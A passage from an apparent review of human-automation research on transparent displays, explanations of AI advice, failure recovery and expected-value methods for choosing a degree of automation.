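The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run similar studies because much of its control-room guidance relies on research from other fields. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report that more automation did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it, particularly on simpler tasks. Responses were faster in only some conditions. These findings closely resemble Schreck's, but the two projects share several researchers, so they are not fully independent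 evidence.

The same programme has examined whether novices can stand in for operators. Researchers first used three experiments to develop a way of testing novices on simplified control-room tasks. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) then gave formerly licensed operators a comparable emergency scenario, with an experimenter playing the senior operator to keep the sessions similar. They concluded that their method of measuring workload was valid for operators too, and that results from digital simulators can apply to older analogue control rooms under some conditions.

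This makes it more reasonable to use students in studies of workload on basic tasks such as checking a gauge, but provides little support for using them to study recovery from automation failures. The experiment varied the type of task and simulator, but not the degree of automation. Operators' main advantage in a failure is also likely to be their knowledge of how the plant behaves when several things go wrong, which simplified tasks give them little chance to use.

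A direct test would have students and licensed operators handle the same unexpected failure in the same automated systems, at two or more degrees of automation. If more automation harmed recovery among students but not among operators, Jamieson and Skraaning would be right to limit the trade-off to simple work. But the simulator would have to be simple enough for students to use, which would remove some of the complexity that Jamieson and Skraaning think makes the difference.

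## Whether transparent displays and active involvement protect failure recovery

Wickens points out that automating less reduces the harm from a failure but also gives up some of the routine benefit. He instead proposes transparency, meaning a graphic or written explanation of what the automation is doing and why. If people handle failures badly because they have lost track of the situation, a good display should fix that without making the automation less useful.

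His main evidence comes from experiments that Fitri Trapsilawati ran with 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid advised them how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. The aid gave perfect advice for several blocks of traffic, then directed an aircraft into the path of another. Controllers' radar screens show traffic from above, which makes altitudes hard to picture, so half the participants also had a side view of the aircraft. The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure.

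Wickens predicted this result, and he counts a clear view of the raw data as transparency. But the side view displayed altitudes, not the aid's reasoning. It gave people information they needed to judge whether a climb was safe, so it might have helped controllers with no aid just as much. The results for awareness also don't quite fit his explanation. The side view improved participants' answers about the traffic in all conditions, but more when the aid was perfectly reliable than when it made mistakes. If better awareness protected people from the failure, one might expect the opposite.

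The failure was also wrong advice that participants could reject, so the experiment doesn't show whether a side view would help someone whose aid had stopped working altogether.

### What a transparent display shows

Engineers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In remote control and computer networking, a transparent system is one that users don't notice, while in human factors it is one whose workings they can see. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, was deliberately made invisible.

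The most influential guide to making automation visible is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It has three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, illustrates them with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers:

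| Level | What the display should convey | On the robot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | Its location, remaining resources and current goal, and what it thinks the squad is doing |
| 2 | Reasoning | The main motive for its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Predictions and their uncertainty | Expected arrival time and resource use, with haloes around icons to mark uncertain information |

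Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. They used four versions of the display, which successively added reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better with the version that added predictions than with the one that stopped at reasoning. Workload did not differ. The effects were small, explaining around 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

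The pattern doesn't match the model well, since level 2 is supposed to help people understand the robot's reasoning, but the improvement came when the display added level 3. The levels were also hard to separate, because even the level 1 display included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which sounds like level 2. Skraaning and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency within and between displays based on the model, and say that a 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues found it too. They concluded that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. If "level 2" means something different in each experiment, the experiments can't show how much reasoning a display should include.

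### Awareness, bad advice and breakdowns

A transparent display could help operators understand what is going on, reject bad advice, or take over after a breakdown. The third is closest to what the 2014 meta-analysis measured, but researchers have studied it the least.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies. Nine measured situation awareness, and the results were split between improvement and no effect. In six studies, people responded to proposals from the automation, such as a plan for sending uncrewed vehicles to defend a base. In another six, people only watched. That leaves five in which they sometimes had to step in.

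Those five studies mostly did not test recovery from a breakdown either. In one, people put a robot back on its track whenever it wandered off. In another, they answered a robot's questions about where to go. In two others, people steered uncrewed aircraft away from hazards. In the fifth, a set of nuclear control-room experiments, operators dealt with plant upsets and, in one case, interruptions to the automation. None of the descriptions matches the standard test of return-to-manual performance, in which automation works reliably for a long time and then becomes unavailable. Researchers sometimes cite this review as evidence that transparency helps people recover from failures, but it provides very little evidence about breakdowns.

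Its evidence about bad advice is better. In three of the studies in which the system made proposals, people with more transparent displays accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Others found no difference in accuracy, and none found a decline. Workload did not rise in any of the six. One study reported slower responses, two reported faster responses and one found no difference in speed.

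An earlier review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), covered five studies, only one of which measured awareness. Displaying an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding more information made it worse.

Pooled estimates of transparency's average effect disagree. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), among other reviews, for the finding that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Rajabiyazdi, who has worked with Skraaning and Jamieson, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Both results can be true if transparency helps with some tasks and not others, but they give a designer little reason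 to assume that it will help with a new one.

Results vary even when the task stays much the same. Three experiments had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice:

- In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), transparency did not make decisions more accurate. People checked the automation less, and they no longer took longer over risky decisions.
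- In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, transparency improved accuracy. But people still did worse with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, and transparency did not reduce that loss.
- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, transparency improved accuracy, speed and workload. Some participants also got feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not make them more accurate.

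Checking less could be good or bad. It saves time, and there may be less to check if the display already contains the relevant facts. But an operator who checks less because the display looks convincing is more likely to miss its errors.

Some of this research has involved professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in collision avoidance, but not workload. Supervising a system requires interpreting what it is doing, but the navigators did not have to take over the ship.

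### When transparency did not help professionals

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two involved automation of individual plant components, such as controllers and protection systems. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and crews could also get spoken information about what the automation was doing. With this transparency, operators responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Transparency therefore came close to improving performance without a trade-off, at least for plant upsets.

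Crews in the first experiment received feedback on what had failed but not why, and they performed better without reporting better awareness. This improvement may therefore not have come through awareness. Awareness did improve in the second experiment, when spoken feedback included the reason for the failure.

In the third experiment, automation carried out procedures for the whole plant, and separate displays listed its current step, past actions and alerts. Operators with these transparent displays detected fewer deviations and verified less information, while their awareness, workload and goal achievement did not change. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency works for automation that behaves like an agent.

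They may be right, but the third experiment both made the automation more extensive and put the information about it on separate displays instead of next to the equipment. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, better placement might solve the problem. An experiment could test this by showing the same agent's activity on separate displays and next to the equipment.

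*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, found a clearer cost. In the study, 24 Army aviators did several flight-related tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work based on a model of their workload. Each aviator did four sessions. The display either showed or hid the automation's state and reasons, and either the aviator chose when to hand over a task or the automation imposed the handover.

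Transparent displays increased aviators' workload (p = 0.002) and made them less efficient at managing multiple tasks and monitoring systems. Aviators also understood the situation and predicted events better when the display hid the automation's reasons (p = 0.005). Choosing when to hand over control had a larger effect on awareness. It helped aviators maintain their understanding of the situation during the handover (p < 0.001) and rely on the automation more appropriately.

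Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the automation's reasons only in particular phases of flight or when the pilot asks for them. This would reduce workload, but a pilot would have no reason to ask if the automation failed without obvious signs. The study reports effects on workload, awareness and trust but not on failure recovery, so a display that is a burden in normal flight might still be worth having when the automation fails.

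The results from the control room and the cockpit are consistent with the idea that information about automation is most likely to help when it appears where people are already looking and answers a question they already have. Otherwise, reading it is an additional task that takes their attention.

### Explanations and wrong AI advice

The AI equivalent of a transparent display is an explanation of the system's advice, such as a list of the features that influenced it most. Designers hope explanations will help people reject wrong advice, but explanations could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

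Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how each of the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. The AI was 98 per cent accurate on ordinary data, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its answers in the experiment were wrong.

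They measured how transparent people thought the AI was, and estimated several routes by which this could affect how often people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one:

| Route | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

By these estimates, seeing how the AI works helps people resist its errors, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, which outweighs the benefit. People who found the AI more transparent therefore followed more wrong advice overall.

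This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers randomised whether people saw explanations, not whether they found the AI transparent, and explanations had only a modest effect on that perception. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people (p of about 0.14). The total effect of perceived transparency on switching to correct advice was 0.174, almost identical to the effect for wrong advice, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that the indirect effects through trust and responsibility were significant only for wrong advice. The simplest reading is that people who find an AI transparent follow its advice more, whether it is right or wrong.

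*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a larger body of data. It re-analysed ten datasets of decisions made with AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Four of the datasets included people who also saw explanations, in 16 conditions. The explanations did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong. The dermatologists made no better decisions with explained advice than with advice alone.

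The vehicle experiments had more success, plausibly because their participants could check the advice against something else. A display that gives a vehicle's fuel and arrival time lets people compare the plan with what the mission requires. A list of the features behind a price estimate mostly describes the model, so someone who doesn't know what the car is worth still doesn't know after reading it. The controllers could also check the advice against their side view. Probably for the same reason, people in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues missed fewer conflicts when a highlighting aid kept working after the aid that resolved conflicts had failed.

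If this is right, designers should ask whether a display would look different when the automation is wrong. An explanation generated from the same faulty data as the advice may look as reasonable as usual.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach keeps people working on the problem themselves, for example by requiring them to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This prevents them from starting with the machine's answer, and they keep practising the skill they would need if it broke down.

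Deciding before seeing advice does not stop people from being misled by it. Everyone in the car-price experiment decided first, yet over 12 decisions they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from wrong to right only 0.6 times. Overall, the advice reduced their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but it was wrong half the time, and few real systems would be. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an independent judgement first as a safeguard, but their experiment can't show how much this helps because both groups did it.

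It can also make people too attached to their own answers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI disagreed with people's own judgement in about a third of cases. When the AI was wrong, people kept their correct answer 80 per cent of the time. When it was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. Of every 100 cases, about 13 were disagreements in which the AI was wrong and 21 were disagreements in which it was right. Compared with always following the AI, sticking to their own answers therefore

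- saved 13 × 0.80 ≈ 10 correct decisions, and
- lost 21 × 0.66 ≈ 14.

These figures don't isolate the effect of deciding first. People decided first in the deepfake and rearrest data, but may not have done so in all ten datasets. The original rearrest study also had a group that saw the prediction first, which would allow a direct comparison, but Berger and colleagues did not use that group.

The effect on time is easier to predict. Someone who makes every decision before seeing the advice does all the work they would have done without it, and then has to consider the advice too. The design can still improve accuracy, but it doesn't save labour, which is often the reason for automating.

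### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger and colleagues go further and propose not showing people the AI's advice at all. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Across the ten datasets, this approach was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person AI advice. It also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions, about as well in two, and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

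The average hides a large difference between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong:

| Accuracy of the tree, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a person who has AI advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |
| Compared with a person alone | +15.9 | −17.2 |

The tree therefore improves routine performance and worsens failure performance. Suppose each person is right with probability p, independently of the other and of the AI. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)². When the AI is wrong, both people have to be right, so its accuracy is p². Compared with one person working alone, the tree gains p(1 − p) in accuracy in the first case and loses the same amount in the second. With p = 0.7, it is right 91 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 49 per cent when the AI is wrong.

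If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the average gain over one person is

a × p(1 − p) − (1 − a) × p(1 − p) = (2a − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. It was right in 77 per cent of these cases, so the tree did well on average. But independent judgement doesn't protect people from the AI's errors here, because the AI's answer in effect counts as one of three votes.

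This design might protect better against an AI breakdown. The first person never sees the AI's advice, so they have had as much practice as someone without an AI and can carry on as before if it fails. The re-analysis did not test this, but it follows fairly directly from the design.

The extra accuracy also takes more labour. The tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the alternative used one person throughout. A fairer comparison would give the people with AI advice a second opinion too. Berger and colleagues also only simulated the tree, by pairing judgements that people had made alone. A real tiebreaker would know that the case had already caused a disagreement, and might take more care over it.

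### Manual turns and failures in training

In continuous work such as flying, there may be no single decision for the operator to make first, but the operator can regularly do the task by hand instead. This lowers routine performance roughly in proportion to the time spent on manual work. If automation raises a performance score from 70 to 90 and is off for a tenth of the time, the average is 88, so the operator loses a tenth of the gain. That would be worthwhile if it largely prevented the drop in performance when the automation fails.

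The evidence that active involvement protects failure recovery is weak. In Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment, scheduled turns at manual control may have kept people aware of the current situation, but the experiment doesn't establish that. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft simulator, students whose aid had been controlling the oxygen for them did worse than the others at controlling it by hand. This suggests that operators should use manual turns to practise the specific task they would have to take over in a breakdown, at a difficulty close to that of a real failure.

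Adaptive automation also gives people turns at manual work. Johnson found that it reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But a system that takes over when the operator is overloaded will return control when things are quiet, so the operator mainly practises the easy parts of the job. Fixing the schedule of manual turns may also cause difficulty, because it stops operators from choosing when the handover happens, and aviators in the Army study kept track of the situation better when they had that choice.

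Trainers can also let people experience automation failures before they start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried this with 24 people using an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. Those who had experienced occasional failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This result is more encouraging than that of the vehicle experiment in which people received feedback with instructions to check carefully. Experiencing an error may teach people something that a warning does not.

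People who check more can still miss errors. In Manzey and colleagues' later experiment, most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Training may therefore need to teach people how to recognize a wrong diagnosis from the data, as well as warn them that a diagnosis can be wrong.

Failure training leaves the automation unchanged, so its main drawbacks are the training time and the extra time people later spend checking advice that is usually right. Operators also experience their first automation failure in a simulator instead of at work. But Bahner and colleagues' experiment was too short to show whether people would still be checking after months of correct advice.

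## Calculating when more automation is worth its failures

Better displays, manual practice and failure training can reduce the harm when automation fails, but they rarely remove it. A designer still has to decide whether the routine gains from more automation outweigh the remaining harm. If gains and losses share a unit, such as money or minutes of delay, the designer can compare systems by expected value, the average result over many uses.

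### The break-even failure probability

Suppose that automation fails in a proportion p of uses. When it works, the result is better than manual work by a gain G. When it fails, the result is worse than manual work by a loss L. Compared with manual work, the average value of each use is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Now compare two systems that fail equally often. The more automated one adds ΔG to the gain and ΔL to the loss. It is the better choice if

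(1 − p) × ΔG > p × ΔL

Solving for p gives the break-even failure probability:

p < ΔG / (ΔG + ΔL)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Degree of automation | Gain when it works | Loss when it fails | Better than the row above if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | 0 | – |
| Low | 1 | 5 | 1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 16.7% |
| Medium | 2 | 20 | 1 / (1 + 15) = 6.25% |
| High | 3 | 200 | 1 / (1 + 180) ≈ 0.55% |

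A low degree of automation is best if the automation fails in 10 per cent of uses, a medium degree if it fails in 2 per cent, and a high degree if it fails in 0.4 per cent. The calculation requires the gain and loss of each system, but not how much more automated one is than another, so it works even though degrees of automation are only ranked.

Making automation more reliable lowers p, which by itself favours the high degree of automation, but it may also raise L, because people miss rare failures more often. Suppose engineers halve the failure probability from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, and operators then check the high system so rarely that its average loss grows from 200 to 1,000. Its break-even probability drops to 1 / (1 + 980), or about 0.10 per cent.

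| Average value per use | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in 0.4% of uses, high system loses 200 | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| Fails in 0.2% of uses, high system loses 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.99 |

The highly automated system has lost more than half its value even though it has become more reliable. Greater reliability reduces the expected loss, p × L, only if L grows by a smaller factor than p shrinks. Here p halves while L grows fivefold, so the expected loss rises to 2.5 times its previous level.

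Suppose a failure costs 1,000 if the operator misses it and nothing if they catch it. A loss of 200 per failure then means that operators miss a fifth of failures. A fivefold increase to 1,000 means that they miss all of them, so the loss can't rise any further. Below a failure probability of 0.10 per cent, the high system is therefore better than the medium one however inattentive its operators are. Between 0.10 and 0.55 per cent, the choice also depends on how often operators miss failures.

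Losses can also grow because people get out of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and can pay for its staff to practise checking. In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors with a very good checker and 86.8 per cent with a weaker one. But with the very good checker it stops paying for practice, so staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first breaks down, compared with 75.0 per cent with the weaker one.

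The better checker raises error detection by 12.5 percentage points while it works and lowers it by 53.5 points when it is unavailable. By the break-even formula, it detects more errors on average unless it is unavailable more than about 19 per cent of the time. The true break-even is higher, because staff start rebuilding their skills as soon as it becomes unavailable, and the 53.5-point loss shrinks to 6 points within ten periods of the model.

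An organisation might still find 21.5 per cent detection unacceptable, even briefly. Gan and Gan treat meeting a minimum detection rate as a separate goal from minimising average cost. In their example, guaranteeing at least 50 per cent detection in every interruption adds about 15 per cent to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. This requirement can't be expressed as an expected value, because averaging lets good performance on most days make up for very bad performance on a few.

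### Separating harm from failure

A failure does no damage if someone stops it in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore split the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm

Better engineering lowers the chance of failure, while approval steps, off switches and attentive operators lower the chance that a failure causes harm. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. They assume that the failure had a 90 per cent chance of causing harm and that the firm could have lost at most about $500 million. From these figures they infer that the deployment had a 98 per cent chance of failing. Under these assumptions, better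 oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing would have cut it to $45 million.

The 98 per cent comes from treating the actual loss as if it were the average loss. A single disaster can't show how often similar deployments would fail, so the example illustrates the formula but isn't evidence about which remedy is better. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that someone still has to estimate the quantities from data. They also derive the best level of automation, which is the point where the next small increase saves only as much as it adds in expected loss. Finding that point requires a numerical scale of automation, which degree of automation does not provide.

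### Whether a person or a machine should respond

Designers also have to decide whether a person or automation should detect failures in the process itself, such as an engine fire. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value criterion for making this choice. It requires the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and how often the process fails. They suggested that the method could also compare different kinds of automation.

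A simple version counts only the costs of errors. Let q be the probability that the process has failed, m the probability of missing a failure and f the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The average cost per case is

q × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − q) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

In this invented example, a miss costs 10,000 and a false alarm costs 10:

| | Misses | False alarms | Average cost if 1 case in 1,000 is a failure | Average cost if 1 case in 10,000 is a failure |
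|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 1% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Automation | 1% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The automation costs less than the person when failures occur more often than about once in 2,250 cases, because it misses fewer of them. Below that rate, the person costs less, because nearly all of the automation's cost comes from false alarms. A designer could reduce false alarms by making the automation less sensitive, but it would then miss more failures. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the same trade-off in warning systems, where keeping misses low raises the false-alarm rate when hazards are rare.

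*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a factory alert that a milk container is empty. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels, and starting to clean a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The operator should follow the alert and start cleaning, rather than inspect first, unless the alert has more than a 750 / (750 + 5,040), or 13 per cent, chance of being wrong. When the operator also thinks the container is empty, that chance is 0.003 per cent. Following the alert is still cheaper when the operator thinks the alert is false. The operator's judgement never changes the best decision, and the paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is zero.

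A person who monitors automation may be worse at detecting failures than one who does the whole job. Calculations like these usually treat the person's miss rate as fixed, but it should be measured with people working in the arrangement the designer is considering.

The best choice can also change within seconds. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) models the decision to stop or continue when an engine-failure alert sounds during take-off. The crew should normally stop below a critical speed and continue above it. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for consequences that depend on the circumstances. In this model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed. Very close to that speed, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, since there is no time to recover from a delay.

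Inagaki also found that pilots could keep the decision throughout only if the display changed from "Engine failure" to "Go" or "Abort". The display would then recommend an action instead of giving information, and people may follow a recommendation when it is wrong. In a later experiment, decisions were less accurate with the new display alone than when the computer could take over if necessary.

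### Predicting how operators will respond

The loss L depends largely on what operators do after a failure, which designers would like to know before they build a system. In 2017, Wickens and a colleague described three software tools, developed with NASA grants, that try to predict this:

- **ADAT** rates the design of flight management systems, the computers that help pilots plan and follow a route.
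- **MIDAS-FAST** simulates an operator moving a robotic arm.
- **S-PRINT** simulates an astronaut who moves the arm while also looking after the cabin's air supply.

All three include a model of how people notice unexpected changes on a display. It predicts that people will notice a change later, or not at all, if they do not expect it, if it is faint, or if they are busy or looking elsewhere. The developers call rare and completely unexpected failures "black swans". These failures have a very low expectancy in the model, which delays the simulated operator's response.

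MIDAS-FAST represents degree of automation by changing where the simulated operator looks. With more automation, the arm moves more smoothly and the operator expects fewer failures. The operator therefore looks less often at the displays that would reveal a wrong path, and loses awareness of what the arm is doing. S-PRINT instead combines degree of automation with how reliable the automation is, how noticeable its failure is, and whether it gives wrong advice or none when it fails. The combined score affects how well the simulated operator copes.

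The developers tested each tool differently:

| Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADAT | Five raters assessed three flight management systems | The ranking matched what experts expected |
| MIDAS-FAST | Predicted responses to failure at three degrees of automation, compared with those of 36 trained participants | Correlation of 0.97 |
| S-PRINT | Predicted times to detect and repair faults, with the aid present or missing and at two levels of workload | Correlations of 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair |

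ADAT's test was fairly easy. One system had known problems and human factors specialists had designed another to fix such problems, so most sensible methods would have ranked them correctly.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they appear to compare only three or four averages. With three points, a correlation of 0.97 has a p-value of about 0.16. With four, 0.88 has a p-value of about 0.12, though 0.99 reaches 0.01. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predictions are the right size. If a tool predicted twice the true repair time in every condition, the correlation would be perfect, but a designer who used those times to calculate L would get the wrong value.

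Another limitation of the S-PRINT test is that it varied how automated the robotic arm was, but the failure was in the aid for the air supply. The test therefore shows that the tool can predict the effects of workload and a missing aid, but it doesn't show that the tool can predict how much worse people do when a more automated aid fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical of such models in general. They write that human factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, and they prefer to build and test prototypes. The three tools are probably more useful for finding weak points early, such as a warning that a busy pilot would overlook, than for estimating L reliably.

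### Measuring how people respond to AI predictions

When an AI system makes many similar judgements, a designer can measure people's responses directly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true.

The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. The method requires this probability to be calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the statements rated at 0.7 really are true. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person is right after seeing x. The designer should automate a case if

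max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise give it to a person. Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because the designer needs no other information about people's behaviour. V already includes the effects of laziness, distrust and overconfidence. This works only if people's accuracy depends on x alone, and not on how the AI expresses it or on which other cases the designer has automated.

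In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with paid incentives for accuracy. They could search the web and saw probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3 per cent), but people and the AI did better on different statements. When the AI was completely uncertain (x = 0.5), people were right 62 per cent of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

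These results suggested automating the confident cases and giving people the rest. In the second stage, new participants tested this policy and four others:

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
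| People judge every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge every case and see one of three broad ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This is a better test than a correlation because it checks the size of each prediction, and the first group had never used most of the policies. The largest error was for people working without the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because the cases that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people, which violates the method's assumption a little.

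Dividing the work helped, but giving people advice on their share added almost nothing. People relied too much on their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain, but this barely reduced accuracy.

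*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory. People who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. But if they overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's, a sufficiently capable AI does better without them. The fact-checkers' judgements overlapped little with the AI's, so they mainly made a different mistake, but that mistake also made automation worthwhile.

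In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, with web access. Working alone, the model was right on 86.4 per cent of statements. The best policy still sent 13.9 per cent of cases to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but raised accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. Having people judge every case with the AI's help would have lowered accuracy to 83.0 per cent. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with the new model, but assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

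The method deals well with ordinary AI errors, because a calibrated probability already reflects how often the AI is wrong, but it doesn't protect against a fault that destroys the calibration. If the AI started giving a probability of 0.95 to statements that are true only 60 per cent of the time, the policy would automate all of them without anyone checking them. The experiment also could not show what happens to people's skills when they see only the cases that are hard for the AI, since each person judged at most 40 statements.

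### The numbers designers do not have

Fact-checking provides thousands of cases with known answers, but designers usually know neither p nor L for rare failures. Inagaki quotes Sheridan as saying that the data needed to divide work between people and machines depend on the context and are "mostly unavailable".

If a system has worked n times without failing, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on p, its failure probability, is about 3/n. In the invented example, a designer would need about 540 uses without a failure to show that p is below 0.55 per cent, and about 2,900 to show that it is below 0.10 per cent. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million uses would take about 30 million uses without a failure. After a major software update, the earlier uses may no longer be good evidence.

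Expert judgement is a poor guide to very small failure probabilities. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) reports that people tend to treat such probabilities, for example one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, as if they were the same. For a failure that costs $100 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per use at the first probability and $1 at the second.

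L is even harder to estimate, because most of it may come from a few very bad outcomes. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 do no damage and the other causes a loss of 20,000. The average loss is 200. But if 40 people in an experiment each face one failure, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the failures does any damage, in which case the experimenters would conclude that failures are harmless.

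*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a bound on how many expert evaluations are enough to certify that a rule for automating tasks is safe. The bound grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the rule meets the quality standard, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. A company that only wants to automate a certain share of its work may need fewer evaluations than one looking for the best possible rule.

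Some inputs to this calculation are also value judgments. The designer of software that recommends surgery has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary operation against the harm of leaving a disease untreated, and the patient may weigh them differently. The same recommendation could then be a failure to the patient and a success to the designer, even if both agree on the diagnosis.

A designer who can't estimate L can run the calculation backwards. The more automated system stops being worthwhile when its extra loss exceeds

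ΔG × (1 − p) / p

If the extra gain is 1 and the evidence shows only that p is below 0.1 per cent, this threshold is at least 999. The designer then has to judge whether the average failure could plausibly do 999 times as much harm as the extra gain does good. A photocopier failure almost certainly couldn't, but an autopilot failure easily could. For the autopilot, a more precise estimate of the routine gain would do little to settle the choice.

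## What experiments with AI assistants show about gains and errors

A hospital deciding whether an AI assistant is worth its errors needs to know how much doctors gain when it is right and how much they lose when it fails. Researchers can measure this with three comparisons, each of which needs a group working without AI:

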